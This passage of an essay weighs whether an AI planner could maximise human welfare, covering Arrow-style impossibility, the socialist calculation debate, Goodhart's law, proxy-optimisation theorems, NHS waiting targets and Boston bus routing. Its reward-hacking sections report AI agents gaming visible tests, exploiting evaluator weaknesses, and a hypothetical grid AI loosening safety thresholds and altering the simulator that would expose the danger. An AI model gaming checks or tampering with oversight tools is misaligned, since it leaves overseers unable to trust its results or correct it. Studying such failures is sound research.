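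A partial ranking rules out fewer plans as the number of aims grows. If an AI scored 1,000 plans on two unrelated aims, an average of only about 7 would be on the frontier. With five aims there would be about 160, and with ten about 765. A planner that treated each citizen's welfare as a separate aim could rule out almost no plans, because nearly every change to a budget leaves somebody worse off. A partial ranking is therefore useful to a planner only after people have agreed to combine many interests into a few measures, or have at least narrowed the range of weights.

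### Three verdicts on the goal

The instruction to "maximise human welfare" is self-contradictory if it means ranking every policy from people's preference orders alone while meeting all of Arrow's conditions. It is also self-contradictory if it means ranking every possible population while respecting all four of Arrhenius's principles. So even a more intelligent AI could not carry out either version.

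If the population is fixed and people's welfare can be compared, "maximise welfare" has more than one coherent reading. Given that instruction, one flawless AI might maximise total welfare while another made the worst-off person as well off as possible. Neither would have made a mistake, and neither could prove that the other had misunderstood the word "welfare".

Maximising welfare becomes a definite goal once somebody decides what welfare is, whose welfare counts, how to compare and combine different people's welfare, and which tastes to judge a policy by when it will change people's tastes. These are value choices. Incommensurable values make them harder, because the people who decide how much weight to give one value against another may not believe that any weight is correct. They can still adopt a weight as a rule for public decisions, much as a court sets a sum for a lost limb without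 claiming that money and limbs have a common measure.

An AI may not be able to make these declarations by asking everyone and combining their answers. *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Roberts, 1996) proves that if citizens can compare only levels and differences of welfare, any method of combining their conflicting comparisons that meets a few mild conditions must adopt one person's view. Combining views becomes possible if citizens can also say that one person is, for example, three times as well off as another, but that kind of comparison is much harder to make sense of. A council could instead vote on rival sets of declarations, but with three or more sets, majority preferences might again form a cycle.

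## Whether a central AI could know enough to plan

After a council settles on an objective and gives it to an AI, the AI still has to find the policies that serve that objective. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether any central planner could do this for a whole economy, in the socialist calculation debate.

Sceptics make three claims that people often confuse: that the calculations are too large for any computer, that the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people who cannot pass it on, and that some of the data do not exist until people trade. Faster algorithms could make the calculations feasible, and AI that learns from people's records and conversations might gather the scattered knowledge, but neither would produce data that do not yet exist.

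### Prices, equations and a computer

The debate began in Vienna after the First World War, when the economist Otto Neurath argued that the war had shown central planning to be feasible, and that money might even become unnecessary. Ludwig von Mises replied in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). As the economist Lynne Kiesling explains in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, Mises accepted the aims of socialism for the sake of argument. He objected that if the state owned every machine and raw material, there would be no market for them and therefore no prices, and without prices the state could not tell a good use from a wasteful one.

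Suppose a city is choosing pipes for a block of flats. One design needs 10 kilograms of copper and 2 hours of labour, and the other needs 30 kilograms of plastic and 5 hours. An engineer can confirm that both work but can't tell which is more economical without prices. If copper costs $9 a kilogram, plastic $2 and labour $25 an hour, the copper pipes cost $140 and the plastic ones $185. If carmakers then bid copper up to $20, the copper pipes cost $250, and the city can tell that it should switch to plastic without knowing anything about cars.

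Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could set such prices itself. It would start with arbitrary prices, then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything left over until supply matched demand. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange considered even this method out of date. He would now answer his critics that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

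Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no planner would ever have all the relevant information about resources, methods and preferences. He accepted that for a planner who did, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had worked out much of that logic by developing linear programming, a method of finding the best plan when each product needs inputs in fixed proportions. The method also gives every resource a "shadow price", which is how much one more unit would improve the plan. A planner with complete data could therefore calculate a useful price for copper without a market.

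### The size of the sums

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long Lange's computer would need. With the best methods he knew of, the number of steps in a linear programme grows at worst in proportion to

$$(m+n)^{3/2}\, n^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

Here n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints, and ε is the error the planner will tolerate. If m grows in proportion to n, the number of steps grows as n to the power of 3.5.

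In 1983 the Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products. Good software in 2012 could plan quantities for that many products in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a plan must also say where everything goes, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With only 1,000 locations, the plan must set 12 billion quantities. A problem 1,000 times larger takes about 30 billion times as many steps, which turns one second into roughly a thousand years. Accepting a rougher plan barely helps, because the allowed error affects the number of steps only through its logarithm. Tolerating an error of 1% instead of 0.1% saves a third of the steps.

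On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, describes finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimisation, and Gil Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, also counts the result as major progress. With earlier algorithms, the guaranteed limit on the number of steps depended partly on the number of digits in the data. If a planner recorded steel stocks to twelve digits instead of six, the calculation might have needed more steps, and each step would have taken longer. With a strongly polynomial algorithm, the limit depends only on the number of quantities and constraints.

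This is a large advance in theory, but it hardly affects Shalizi's estimate. He arrives at a thousand years because of the number of goods and places, and the new algorithm still needs more steps as those increase. A polynomial limit on the number of steps can also grow very quickly. According to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025), a landmark 2001 limit for the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programmes, included a term raised to the power of 30. Doubling that term multiplies the limit by about a billion.

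A different line of research shortens the estimate more. In 2019, Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song proved that solving a linear programme takes roughly as long as multiplying two large tables of numbers. At the time, this meant that the solving time grew as the problem's size raised to a power of about 2.37. At that rate, a problem 1,000 times larger takes about 13 million times as long, so a one-second calculation would take five months. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, report that OpenAI has since reduced the power for multiplying tables to 2.25 and proved that no method using only ordinary arithmetic can beat it. The plan would still take two months. These figures compare rates of growth, and the algorithms behind them may be far too cumbersome to run.

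Fixed costs are a harder problem. Linear programming assumes that the ten-thousandth nappy costs as much to make as the first, but a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs a great deal even if the plane is empty, and nobody can run half a flight. Shalizi noted that no general method handles such problems efficiently. AI has made progress here too. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) describes OpenAI's disproof of a long-standing conjecture that the time needed to solve a standard hard problem must grow exponentially with its size. The new algorithm's running time still grows faster than any polynomial. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), Lance Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the software people already use, and he thinks few practical problems remain that existing methods cannot handle.

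Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist at Glasgow University, has long argued that planning is computable. His *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* starts from a list of how much of each good the economy should produce: "We do not concern ourselves with how these plan requirements are arrived at." Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, replied that Cockshott had solved an easier problem. If every good has one fixed recipe, adding up the inputs is quick. With 12 billion goods and 100 inputs for each, one round of the calculation needs about a trillion multiplications, which is little work for a modern computer. Cockshott's method leaves out the slower work of deciding what to make and whether to use, say, copper or plastic.

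Planners could also break the problem into parts and solve each separately. Shalizi observes that each part would then look much like a firm, and that the parts would need something like prices to coordinate them. He accepts that planning works for a problem of limited size with good data and a clear objective. Dividing San Diego's homelessness budget among a few hundred programmes is a tiny calculation by these standards. An AI that set taxes and budgets but left shops to sell coats would rarely run out of computing power, but it would need to know a great deal about the shops and their customers.

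### Knowledge that stays on the spot

In Hayek's best-known examples, one person knows that a lorry is about to travel half-empty, and another knows of surplus stock that would cover a shortage. Hayek thought that a central office could not collect such small facts before they went out of date, and that many people could not put what they knew into words. He wanted to leave decisions to the people on the spot, who could learn from prices what they needed to know about everyone else.

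Prices leave out information that buyers need. A factory manager who sees the price of copper rise cannot tell from the price alone whether the cause is a two-week strike or ten years of rising demand, although the cause should affect whether the factory redesigns its products. In *Against Hayek*, Cockshott and Cottrell (2007) treat prices as a telecommunications system that loses information. A planner with full records might therefore know more than prices convey. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) suggests that AI may have changed the argument, even if Hayek was right about decentralisation.

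Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model the dispute with a head office and two managers, who might each run a café. The managers decide how much effort to put into learning local tastes, and no contract can specify that effort in advance. The three parties later share the proceeds according to the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that credits each party with the amount it adds on joining the business, averaged over every possible order of joining.

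Three parties can arrive in six orders. In three, a manager arrives before head office and gets credit for what she can achieve alone. In one, she joins head office before the other manager does. In the remaining two, she arrives last, when everything is already in use, so who owns the cafés makes no difference. Suppose an extra hour of her effort is worth $60 with head office and one café, and $12 alone in a café she owns. Owning the café then gives her a sixth of $60 plus half of $12, or $16, for that hour.

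If head office owns both cafés, she can do nothing alone and loses the $6. But head office can now coordinate the two, for example by buying in bulk. If that doubles the value of her effort, she gets a sixth of $120, or $20, and works harder than she would as an owner. In general, central control wins if

$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

where λ is the multiple by which coordination raises the value of her effort, and α is the share of that value, before coordination, that she could produce alone. In the example, α is 12 ÷ 60, or 0.2, so coordination has to multiply the value of her effort by more than 1.6. If she could produce half the value alone, it would have to multiply it by more than 2.5. Central control may win below these thresholds too, because it also gives head office a stronger reason to invest.

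Hayek's argument enters the model as a restriction on who can own knowledge. If only the manager can know her customers' tastes, owning the second café does not help head office when it deals with her alone, because it cannot run that café without the other manager's knowledge. The gain from coordination disappears from her side of the calculation, but she still loses her $6:

| Manager's reward for the extra hour | Head office owns both cafés | Managers own the cafés |
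|---|---|---|
| Knowledge can be transferred | $20 | $16 |
| Knowledge cannot be transferred | $10 | $16 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI moves more and more of the economy from the bottom row to the top. It digitises records, learns skills from recordings of experts at work, and finds patterns nobody had noticed. It also lets head office deal with more information at once. With 100 cafés and the same α of 0.2, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 12 if head office can track only ten cafés, but by only 1.2 if it can track all 100.

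Some firms centralised decisions long before current AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies had a computer system that told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. These cases show that a central office can collect and use some local knowledge. They are weaker evidence about a housing department, where a caseworker may know things that no cash register would record. Anyone who applied the formula there would also first have to estimate both of its numbers.

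Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe several forces that favour local control:

- Some knowledge is hard to record, such as what a person's face or tone of voice reveals. AI also does worst on rare cases and unusual tastes, for which there are few data.
- Distance causes delays, so a rover on Mars has to act without waiting for Earth. Even a world run by AIs might need many local decision-makers, because nobody can foresee every situation and write instructions for it.
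- Laws on privacy, competition and professional licensing can keep decisions apart, and people may simply want a human judge or pilot.
- Head office's own knowledge can travel outwards. A small clinic with an AI might be able to do work that once required a large hospital.

They expect the limits on what AI can record and process to matter less as AI improves, and conclude that it will bring much more centralisation overall. But their model assumes that knowledge moves to head office once this is technically possible. A manager who hands over everything she knows also loses her bargaining power, so she has a reason to withhold some of her knowledge. They acknowledge the related problem that centralisation may discourage people from acquiring skills.

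### Data that trading creates

Walmart can plan well partly because it operates in a market. Its managers can see what customers pay and what rivals charge, and they can judge from profits whether a plan worked. An AI that replaced the whole market would lose these signals. The economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, whom Kiesling quotes, argue that the prices a planner needs cannot emerge without private property and exchange. Kiesling distinguishes computation, which processes data, from calculation, in which people judge what they would give up for something. She concludes that an AI cannot perform calculation without human input.

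A tenant may not know whether she would pay $200 a month more to halve her journey to work until she has to choose between two real flats. Before then, she hasn't decided what the shorter journey is worth to her, so an AI cannot find out. An AI could offer her the choice, but doing the same for every flat and every tenant would recreate a housing market.

This is a strong argument against an AI that abolishes markets, but a much weaker one against an AI that governs alongside them. In Zheng and colleagues' simulation, workers kept trading wood and stone while the AI set their taxes. Governments also have to decide about street safety, prisons and clean air, which have no ordinary market prices under any system. An elected council already has to guess what its residents would give up for a safer street, so an AI that also had to guess would be no worse off.

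Defenders of markets add that trading reveals new possibilities as well as existing preferences. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that abolishing the market would abolish entrepreneurs, whose initiative neither AI nor careful planning could recreate. Boettke makes a similar case in *Markets and Machines* (Boettke and Giguère). Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, frames the argument as a distinction between prediction and discovery.

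The Soviet electronics industry gives this argument some support. An article from the IMF (2025) compares Silicon Valley, where inventors moved between start-ups running many experiments at once, with Zelenograd, where officials in Moscow directed innovation. Soviet planners could manage standardised work but struggled when technology was uncertain. But as Shalizi points out, the American state paid for much early microelectronics and for satellite navigation. The comparison therefore supports many independent experimenters more clearly than it supports private ownership. A government that used an AI planner could still fund rival teams.

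Some AI developers share Hayek's doubts. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines wrote that central planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately by those who acquired it", in a passage that DBx quotes on the blog Cafe Hayek. It thinks gathering knowledge for one central intelligence faces the same obstacle. This objection is about collecting knowledge that people already have, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence from retailing suggests that companies have already collected some of it.

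### Getting people to tell the truth

People may prefer to lie even when they could pass on what they know. Suppose a factory can make 120 tonnes of steel, but its manager reports a capacity of 100. The planner sets a target of 100, and the manager delivers 105 and collects a bonus. The country loses 15 tonnes, and the planner has a false figure to use next year. Shalizi regards such misreporting as more serious than ordinary statistical error, which planners can allow for, and says there is no good mathematical way to deal with it.

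Economists have designed procedures in which people do best by reporting honestly how much they value something. The simplest is an auction that William Vickrey described in 1961. Suppose a city has one medical scanner, and two clinics value it at $50,000 and $40,000 a year. Each submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder gets the scanner but pays the lower bid. Neither clinic can gain by lying unless they collude. If both are honest, the first clinic pays $40,000 for a scanner worth $50,000 to it. If the second clinic bids $60,000 instead, it wins but pays $50,000 for a scanner worth $40,000 to it.

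The auction depends on the clinics having money to spend, so the bids reflect what bidders can pay as well as what they need. A clinic in a poor district might bid less for a scanner than a richer clinic would, even if the scanner would save more lives in the poor district. Homeless people could not bid for shelter at all. The clinics could also agree beforehand to keep their bids low. A planner can get honest information this way in some cases, but partly by running a market.

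An AI could also check reports against other evidence. It could estimate roughly how much the steelworks could produce from its electricity bills and deliveries. According to the IMF article, Soviet planners lacked benchmarks for monitoring factories. An AI that compared hundreds of similar plants would have them. But no meter measures whether a tenant is as unhappy as she says, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer's planner relies on such reports from citizens. Doing without these reports would require extensive surveillance, which Zou counts among the main dangers of comprehensive AI planning.

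### How well AI predicts people

A planner with honest data about the present still has to predict what people will do next. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for more than 4,000 American families when the child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, collected from the child's birth to the age of nine.

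The best entries in the challenge explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, but only about 5% in each of the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model with four variables did almost as well. This shows that thousands of facts about a family can add little to a few well-chosen ones, although the challenge predates modern language models and so does not show how well AI could do now.

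A plan can work even when predictions about individuals are poor. An insurer can forecast how many drivers will crash without knowing which ones. A planner mainly needs to know how a policy would change the average, and language models have done better at predicting something like this. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4, then a leading model, predict the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans, with 476 measured effects. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85. It was just as high for unpublished experiments, whose results the model could not have memorised.

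Such experiments typically ask people to read something and answer questions a few minutes later. A correlation also shows only that the model could distinguish larger effects from smaller ones, but a city deciding whether a rent subsidy is worth its cost needs to know the size of the effect. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), by Marcel Binz and colleagues, describes a language model trained to predict choices rather than opinions. Trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments, it predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' existing models did. These were still choices in laboratory tasks, not decisions about whether to change jobs or leave a city.

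Simulations of particular people have had weaker results. Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) gave language models real people's answers to hundreds of earlier questions, one person per model, and compared these "digital twins" with the people themselves in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was about 0.2. The twins also varied less than the people did, so a planner who polled them would underestimate how much residents disagree. Detailed personal information did not noticeably improve estimates of what the whole population thought. The twins were more accurate for educated people with higher incomes and moderate politics, who are not the people a homelessness policy most affects.

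The tests closest to economic policy are the least encouraging. In 2026 Regmi and colleagues' simulated townspeople spent far less of a windfall than real households do, and Mi and colleagues' model could barely predict how a given household would change its working hours. Both results fall far short of the accuracy needed for Berdoz and Wattenhofer's guarantee to hold. A city would learn more about how people respond to a rent subsidy from a pilot than from a simulation, though an AI could help it choose which subsidy to try first.

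## What happens when an imperfect measure of welfare is maximised

A planner with perfect forecasts would still need an objective to maximise, and any objective a council writes down will leave out part of what its residents care about. Even if a complete objective exists, the planner can work only with quantities that somebody records. Each is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, as test scores are for education. Maximising a proxy is harmless in some cases and ruinous in others, and researchers have identified some of the conditions that determine which.

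### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government relies on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*). Exam results, for example, become a worse measure of teaching once teachers drill pupils for the exam.

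Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, is that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more people distort both the indicator and the activity it is meant to monitor. Pupils drilled for a test, for example, get a worse education as well as misleading marks.

The economist Robert Lucas made a related criticism of forecasts in 1976. Post-war data had seemed to show that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. But when governments tolerated inflation to create jobs, workers and firms came to expect it and built it into wages and prices, and the relationship broke down. An AI planner could have the right objective and still fail in this way, because its world model would have learned how people behaved under earlier policies.

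### A city that counts only housing

Suppose a city divides $100 million between housing and schools, spending x million on housing and y million on schools. Its residents' welfare is √x + √y, so each extra million spent on either one adds less than the one before. The city gives an AI planner an objective that counts only x.

| Housing (x) | Schools (y) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 14.07 |
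| 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 60 | 40 | 14.07 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.65 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

Starting from 40, the proxy and welfare rise together at first, so anyone who checked the early results would think the objective was good. Welfare peaks at 50 and is back where it started at 60. The last $10 million moved out of schools does more damage than the $40 million before it. The harm from maximising the proxy therefore depends heavily on how far the planner increases it.

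Some errors in a measure do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a measure that is too high by the same amount for every option, which leaves the ranking unchanged. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected score can never lower the expected value of the real goal. They found that almost no imperfect proxy meets this standard.

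### What happens to whatever the objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of the city's problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. People always want more of each attribute, and resources are limited. If the AI settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value, because the AI could otherwise reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes.

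That outcome is not always a disaster. The main theorem identifies when it is, using the condition that the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact for every number u. Here s is a state of the world, C(s) ≤ 0 means that resources allow it, and U is people's true utility. Compactness roughly means that a society that keeps moving in any one direction eventually reaches a state that is either unaffordable or worse than u. Diminishing returns of a fairly ordinary kind are enough to meet the condition. It holds if and only if maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to any level one cares to name, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the city, spending on schools cannot fall below zero, so welfare stops falling at 10.

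Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive two remedies. One is to forbid the AI from changing anything its objective omits. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, but somebody has to know what the objective omits and how to hold it steady. This remedy can also leave the AI with little to do. The city has already spent its whole budget, so an AI that must leave schools alone cannot add a dollar to housing without finding savings.

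The other remedy is for people to update the objective at regular intervals, each time telling the AI to pursue the attributes that currently yield the most utility for the resources they use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to steady improvement if the AI wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the people supervising it. If the city reviewed its objective after every $5 million, it would stop at 50, the best point. If it waited until the AI had moved $30 million, welfare would be 13.84, lower than at the start. A council that updates its objective every four years therefore needs some limit on how much an AI can change between updates. The council also needs to know what residents value most at the time, which an AI cannot learn from the proxy.

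Combining the two remedies works best in theory. If people repeatedly pair the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value and hold the rest fixed, the process converges on the best possible state.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the theorem is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the outcome depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. In one of his examples, utility is the sum of happiness and beauty, and the AI maximises only happiness. A society that starts with 3 of each falls from a total of 6 to about 4.25, but one that starts with 2 of each rises from 4 to the same 4.25. The theorem is too strong because its condition excludes any utility function with a floor, although proxies can fail badly even when there is one. Both criticisms are fair. They make the danger less absolute, since a poorly run city might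 gain from a crude objective that would harm a well-run one, but also more widespread.

Neth also points out that a proxy might include every attribute but give them the wrong weights, or might measure something that is only correlated with the goal.

### Rare but enormous errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study proxies of this last kind. They treat a measure as the true goal plus an error, and find that how well the highest-scoring options serve the goal depends mainly on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. Height has a light tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy tail, since some people are many thousands of times as rich as average.

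If the goal and the error both follow the bell curve and the goal has four times the variance, about four-fifths of any high score reflects the goal. A plan that scores 20 is then better, on average, than one that scores 10. With heavy-tailed errors, the plans with the highest scores may be those that the measure overrates most. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal can then safely pick out only roughly the top 49% of options. Safely picking out the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995, and a planner that picks the best of a million budgets is far more selective than that.

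Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, distinguish four possible results of pushing a measure ever higher:

| Result | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | It reaches its maximum, and the measure stays informative |
| Benign | It reaches its maximum, although the measure becomes uninformative |
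| Weak | It stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also drop the assumption that the error is unrelated to the goal. In one of their examples, the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest, and with one choice of parameters, demanding a score ten times as high cuts the expected value of the goal to a hundredth of what it was. Nobody has established whether the errors in measures of social welfare have heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that algorithms that change their surroundings are especially likely to produce them, and an AI planner would change its surroundings more than most.

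Language models show a milder pattern. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained models against an imperfect imitation of a judge. As training moved a model further from its starting point, its score from the real judge rose and then fell.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how small an error can be and still allow a catastrophe. If people regard no state of the world as perfect, misjudging the value of one state is enough. At a railway junction with four possible settings, an AI might value three correctly but wrongly rate the fourth, in which two trains collide, as the best. If it optimises perfectly, it will choose the collision. This shows only that such a mistake is possible, not that training is likely to produce it.

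The result supports limiting how hard an AI optimises. Cross and colleagues favour "quantilizers", which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of options. If an AI has 1,000 options and gives a disastrous one the highest score, a maximiser will always pick it, whereas a quantilizer that draws from the top 10% has a 1 in 100 chance of picking it. But the quantilizer will usually miss the best option too.

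In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion about any fixed objective based only on outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable AI causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. An AI of limited ability can still do some good, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". In their example, an AI runs a power grid and is rewarded for preventing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger, steps an incompetent AI would not have managed.

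### Waiting times in English hospitals

The National Health Service (NHS) in England tried maximising a proxy in the 2000s. Britain had set targets for hospital waiting times in 1991, but from 2001 the government in England also published star ratings and penalised hospitals that did badly. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this system "targets and terror" and argued that it assumed that the part of health care with targets could represent the whole and that gaming did not matter.

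Waits in England fell "sharply and steadily", according to the health policy writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, the university where Gwyn Bevan worked. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) reports that England and Wales had similar policies, hospital systems and resources before 2001, and afterwards differed mainly in what happened to hospitals that missed their targets. Long waits remained much more common in Wales, which suggests that England's penalties caused the difference.

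Some hospitals shortened waits by neglecting care that had no target. The clinical director of Bristol Eye Hospital told a parliamentary committee that the hospital had met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and that 25 patients had lost vision as a result. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* reports a later evaluation by the economist Graham Cookson, who found that the targets reduced waits but worsened other measures of quality, such as readmissions.

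Hospital care is also hard to measure. Bevan and Hood's *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* compares good measures, such as waiting times, to dials. It describes a larger group of measures, including death rates, as "tin openers", which can prompt questions but often give false alarms or miss real problems. There were no usable data on much of clinical quality. When a hospital reported that it had met its targets, neither the government nor the public could tell whether all was well.

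Bevan (2009), in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, still concluded that targets had brought real improvements. That seems reasonable, because patients had been waiting a very long time and a large reduction was worth some loss elsewhere. The NHS was probably in the early part of the curve, where the proxy and welfare mostly rise together. An AI that could reorganise every clinic in the country to shorten waits might go well past the point where welfare starts to fall.

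### Whether more capable AI games its objective more

An AI system is "reward hacking" when it scores well by exploiting a flaw in its objective. Most of the recent studies use programming tasks, where researchers can compare the score the AI was told to raise with a better measure that it never saw. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a set of visible tests. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, but none did as well on them as on the visible ones.

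The gap also grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile across runs rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the program. One agent, asked to write a compiler, produced 2,900 lines of code that mostly memorised the test inputs. But honest mistakes can also make a program fail hidden tests, so stronger models may do better partly because they are more skilled rather than better behaved.

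Other tests look for the exploits themselves, with mixed results:

- *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found no exploits by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5, which were also among the most successful models at the tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used exploits 13.9% of the time.
- *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the rate for DeepSeek-V3, from which R1-Zero was trained, was only 0.6%. This points to the training rather than the size of the model.
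- *EvilGenie* (2025) found that more capable Anthropic reasoning models cheated less, but that o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated at a higher rate on ambiguous problems.
- *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) points the other way. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended its training with a hack rate of 8%, while models with 7 to 8 billion reached 45% to 50%.

These results are compatible if greater capability helps a model both to find loopholes and to solve the task as intended. Which effect dominates probably depends on how developers train the model and how hard the task is. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, and a government would have to test a more capable model before concluding that it was safer or more dangerous. Researchers could write hidden tests for the programming tasks because they knew what the finished program should do,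 an advantage that government lacks.

### An AI that knows what people meant

The obvious reply is that a capable AI would not be so literal. If told to shorten hospital waits, it would understand that nobody wanted patients to go blind. This is a good reply to the old stories about wishes granted too literally, and today's language models do usually understand the purpose of a loosely worded request.

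Marklund and colleagues' main theorem rests on a weak assumption, that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Human values are more regular than that, since anyone who knows that people dislike blackouts in January can guess that they dislike them in February. Marklund and colleagues try to allow for this by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that there would still be too many groups to specify. But they assume that an AI learns nothing about one group from another, and a model trained on a vast amount of human writing might be able to make such inferences.

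But understanding a goal does not guarantee pursuing it. The managers in Bristol knew what ministers wanted, but they cancelled appointments because they would be punished for missing the target. An AI whose training rewarded high scores could be in a similar position. In SpecBench, the instructions told the agents that users would combine the features, but many still built programs whose features worked only one at a time. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models scored well on the visible objective and poorly on hidden safety goals, even when they had not been trained on the task.

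Knowing what an evaluator looks for can even help a model to cheat. Of the models compared in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 scored highest when tested directly on its evaluator's weaknesses. It exploited them in 48% of cases, which was less often than other instruction-tuned models, so safety training may have partly restrained it.

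The reply also assumes that people meant something definite. Korinek and Balwit divide the task of giving an AI a goal into three steps: working out what one wants, conveying it, and getting the AI to act on it. An AI that understands language well helps mostly with the second. If a council has never decided how many delayed follow-ups it would accept for a shorter waiting list, there is no intention for the AI to discover. Its best guess is another proxy, and maximising that guess carries the same risks as maximising a formula. An AI that understood its instructions would notice that the council had not decided this and ask before cancelling any appointments.

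## What happened when public bodies optimised real decisions

Public bodies were using formulas and algorithms to allocate buses, medicines and kidneys long before Albania gave a chatbot the rank of minister. Their experience is a rough test of Rittel and Webber's distinction between tame and wicked problems. If the distinction is a good guide, these bodies should have done well where people had agreed in advance on the aim and how to judge success, and badly elsewhere.

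### Boston's buses and school bells

In 2017 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won a contest to redesign school transport in Boston. The school district wanted fewer buses, so the team wrote an algorithm that assigned pupils to stops, stops to routes and buses to routes. The algorithm cut the fleet by 7% that summer, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. The law professor Ellen Goodman reports in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that the district kept the routes, which save an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year.

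The same team then worked out new start times for the schools. The district wanted to give teenagers more sleep, get young children home before dark, support pupils with special needs, cut costs, and divide good start times more fairly between racial groups. These aims conflict because one bus serves several schools in a morning. If high schools start later, other schools must start earlier or the district must pay for more buses.

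| | Before | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| High school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| White elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 10% | Just under half |
| Latino elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 27% | Just under half |
| Black elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 31% | Just under half |
| Elementary schools starting at 7:15 | 6 | 29 |

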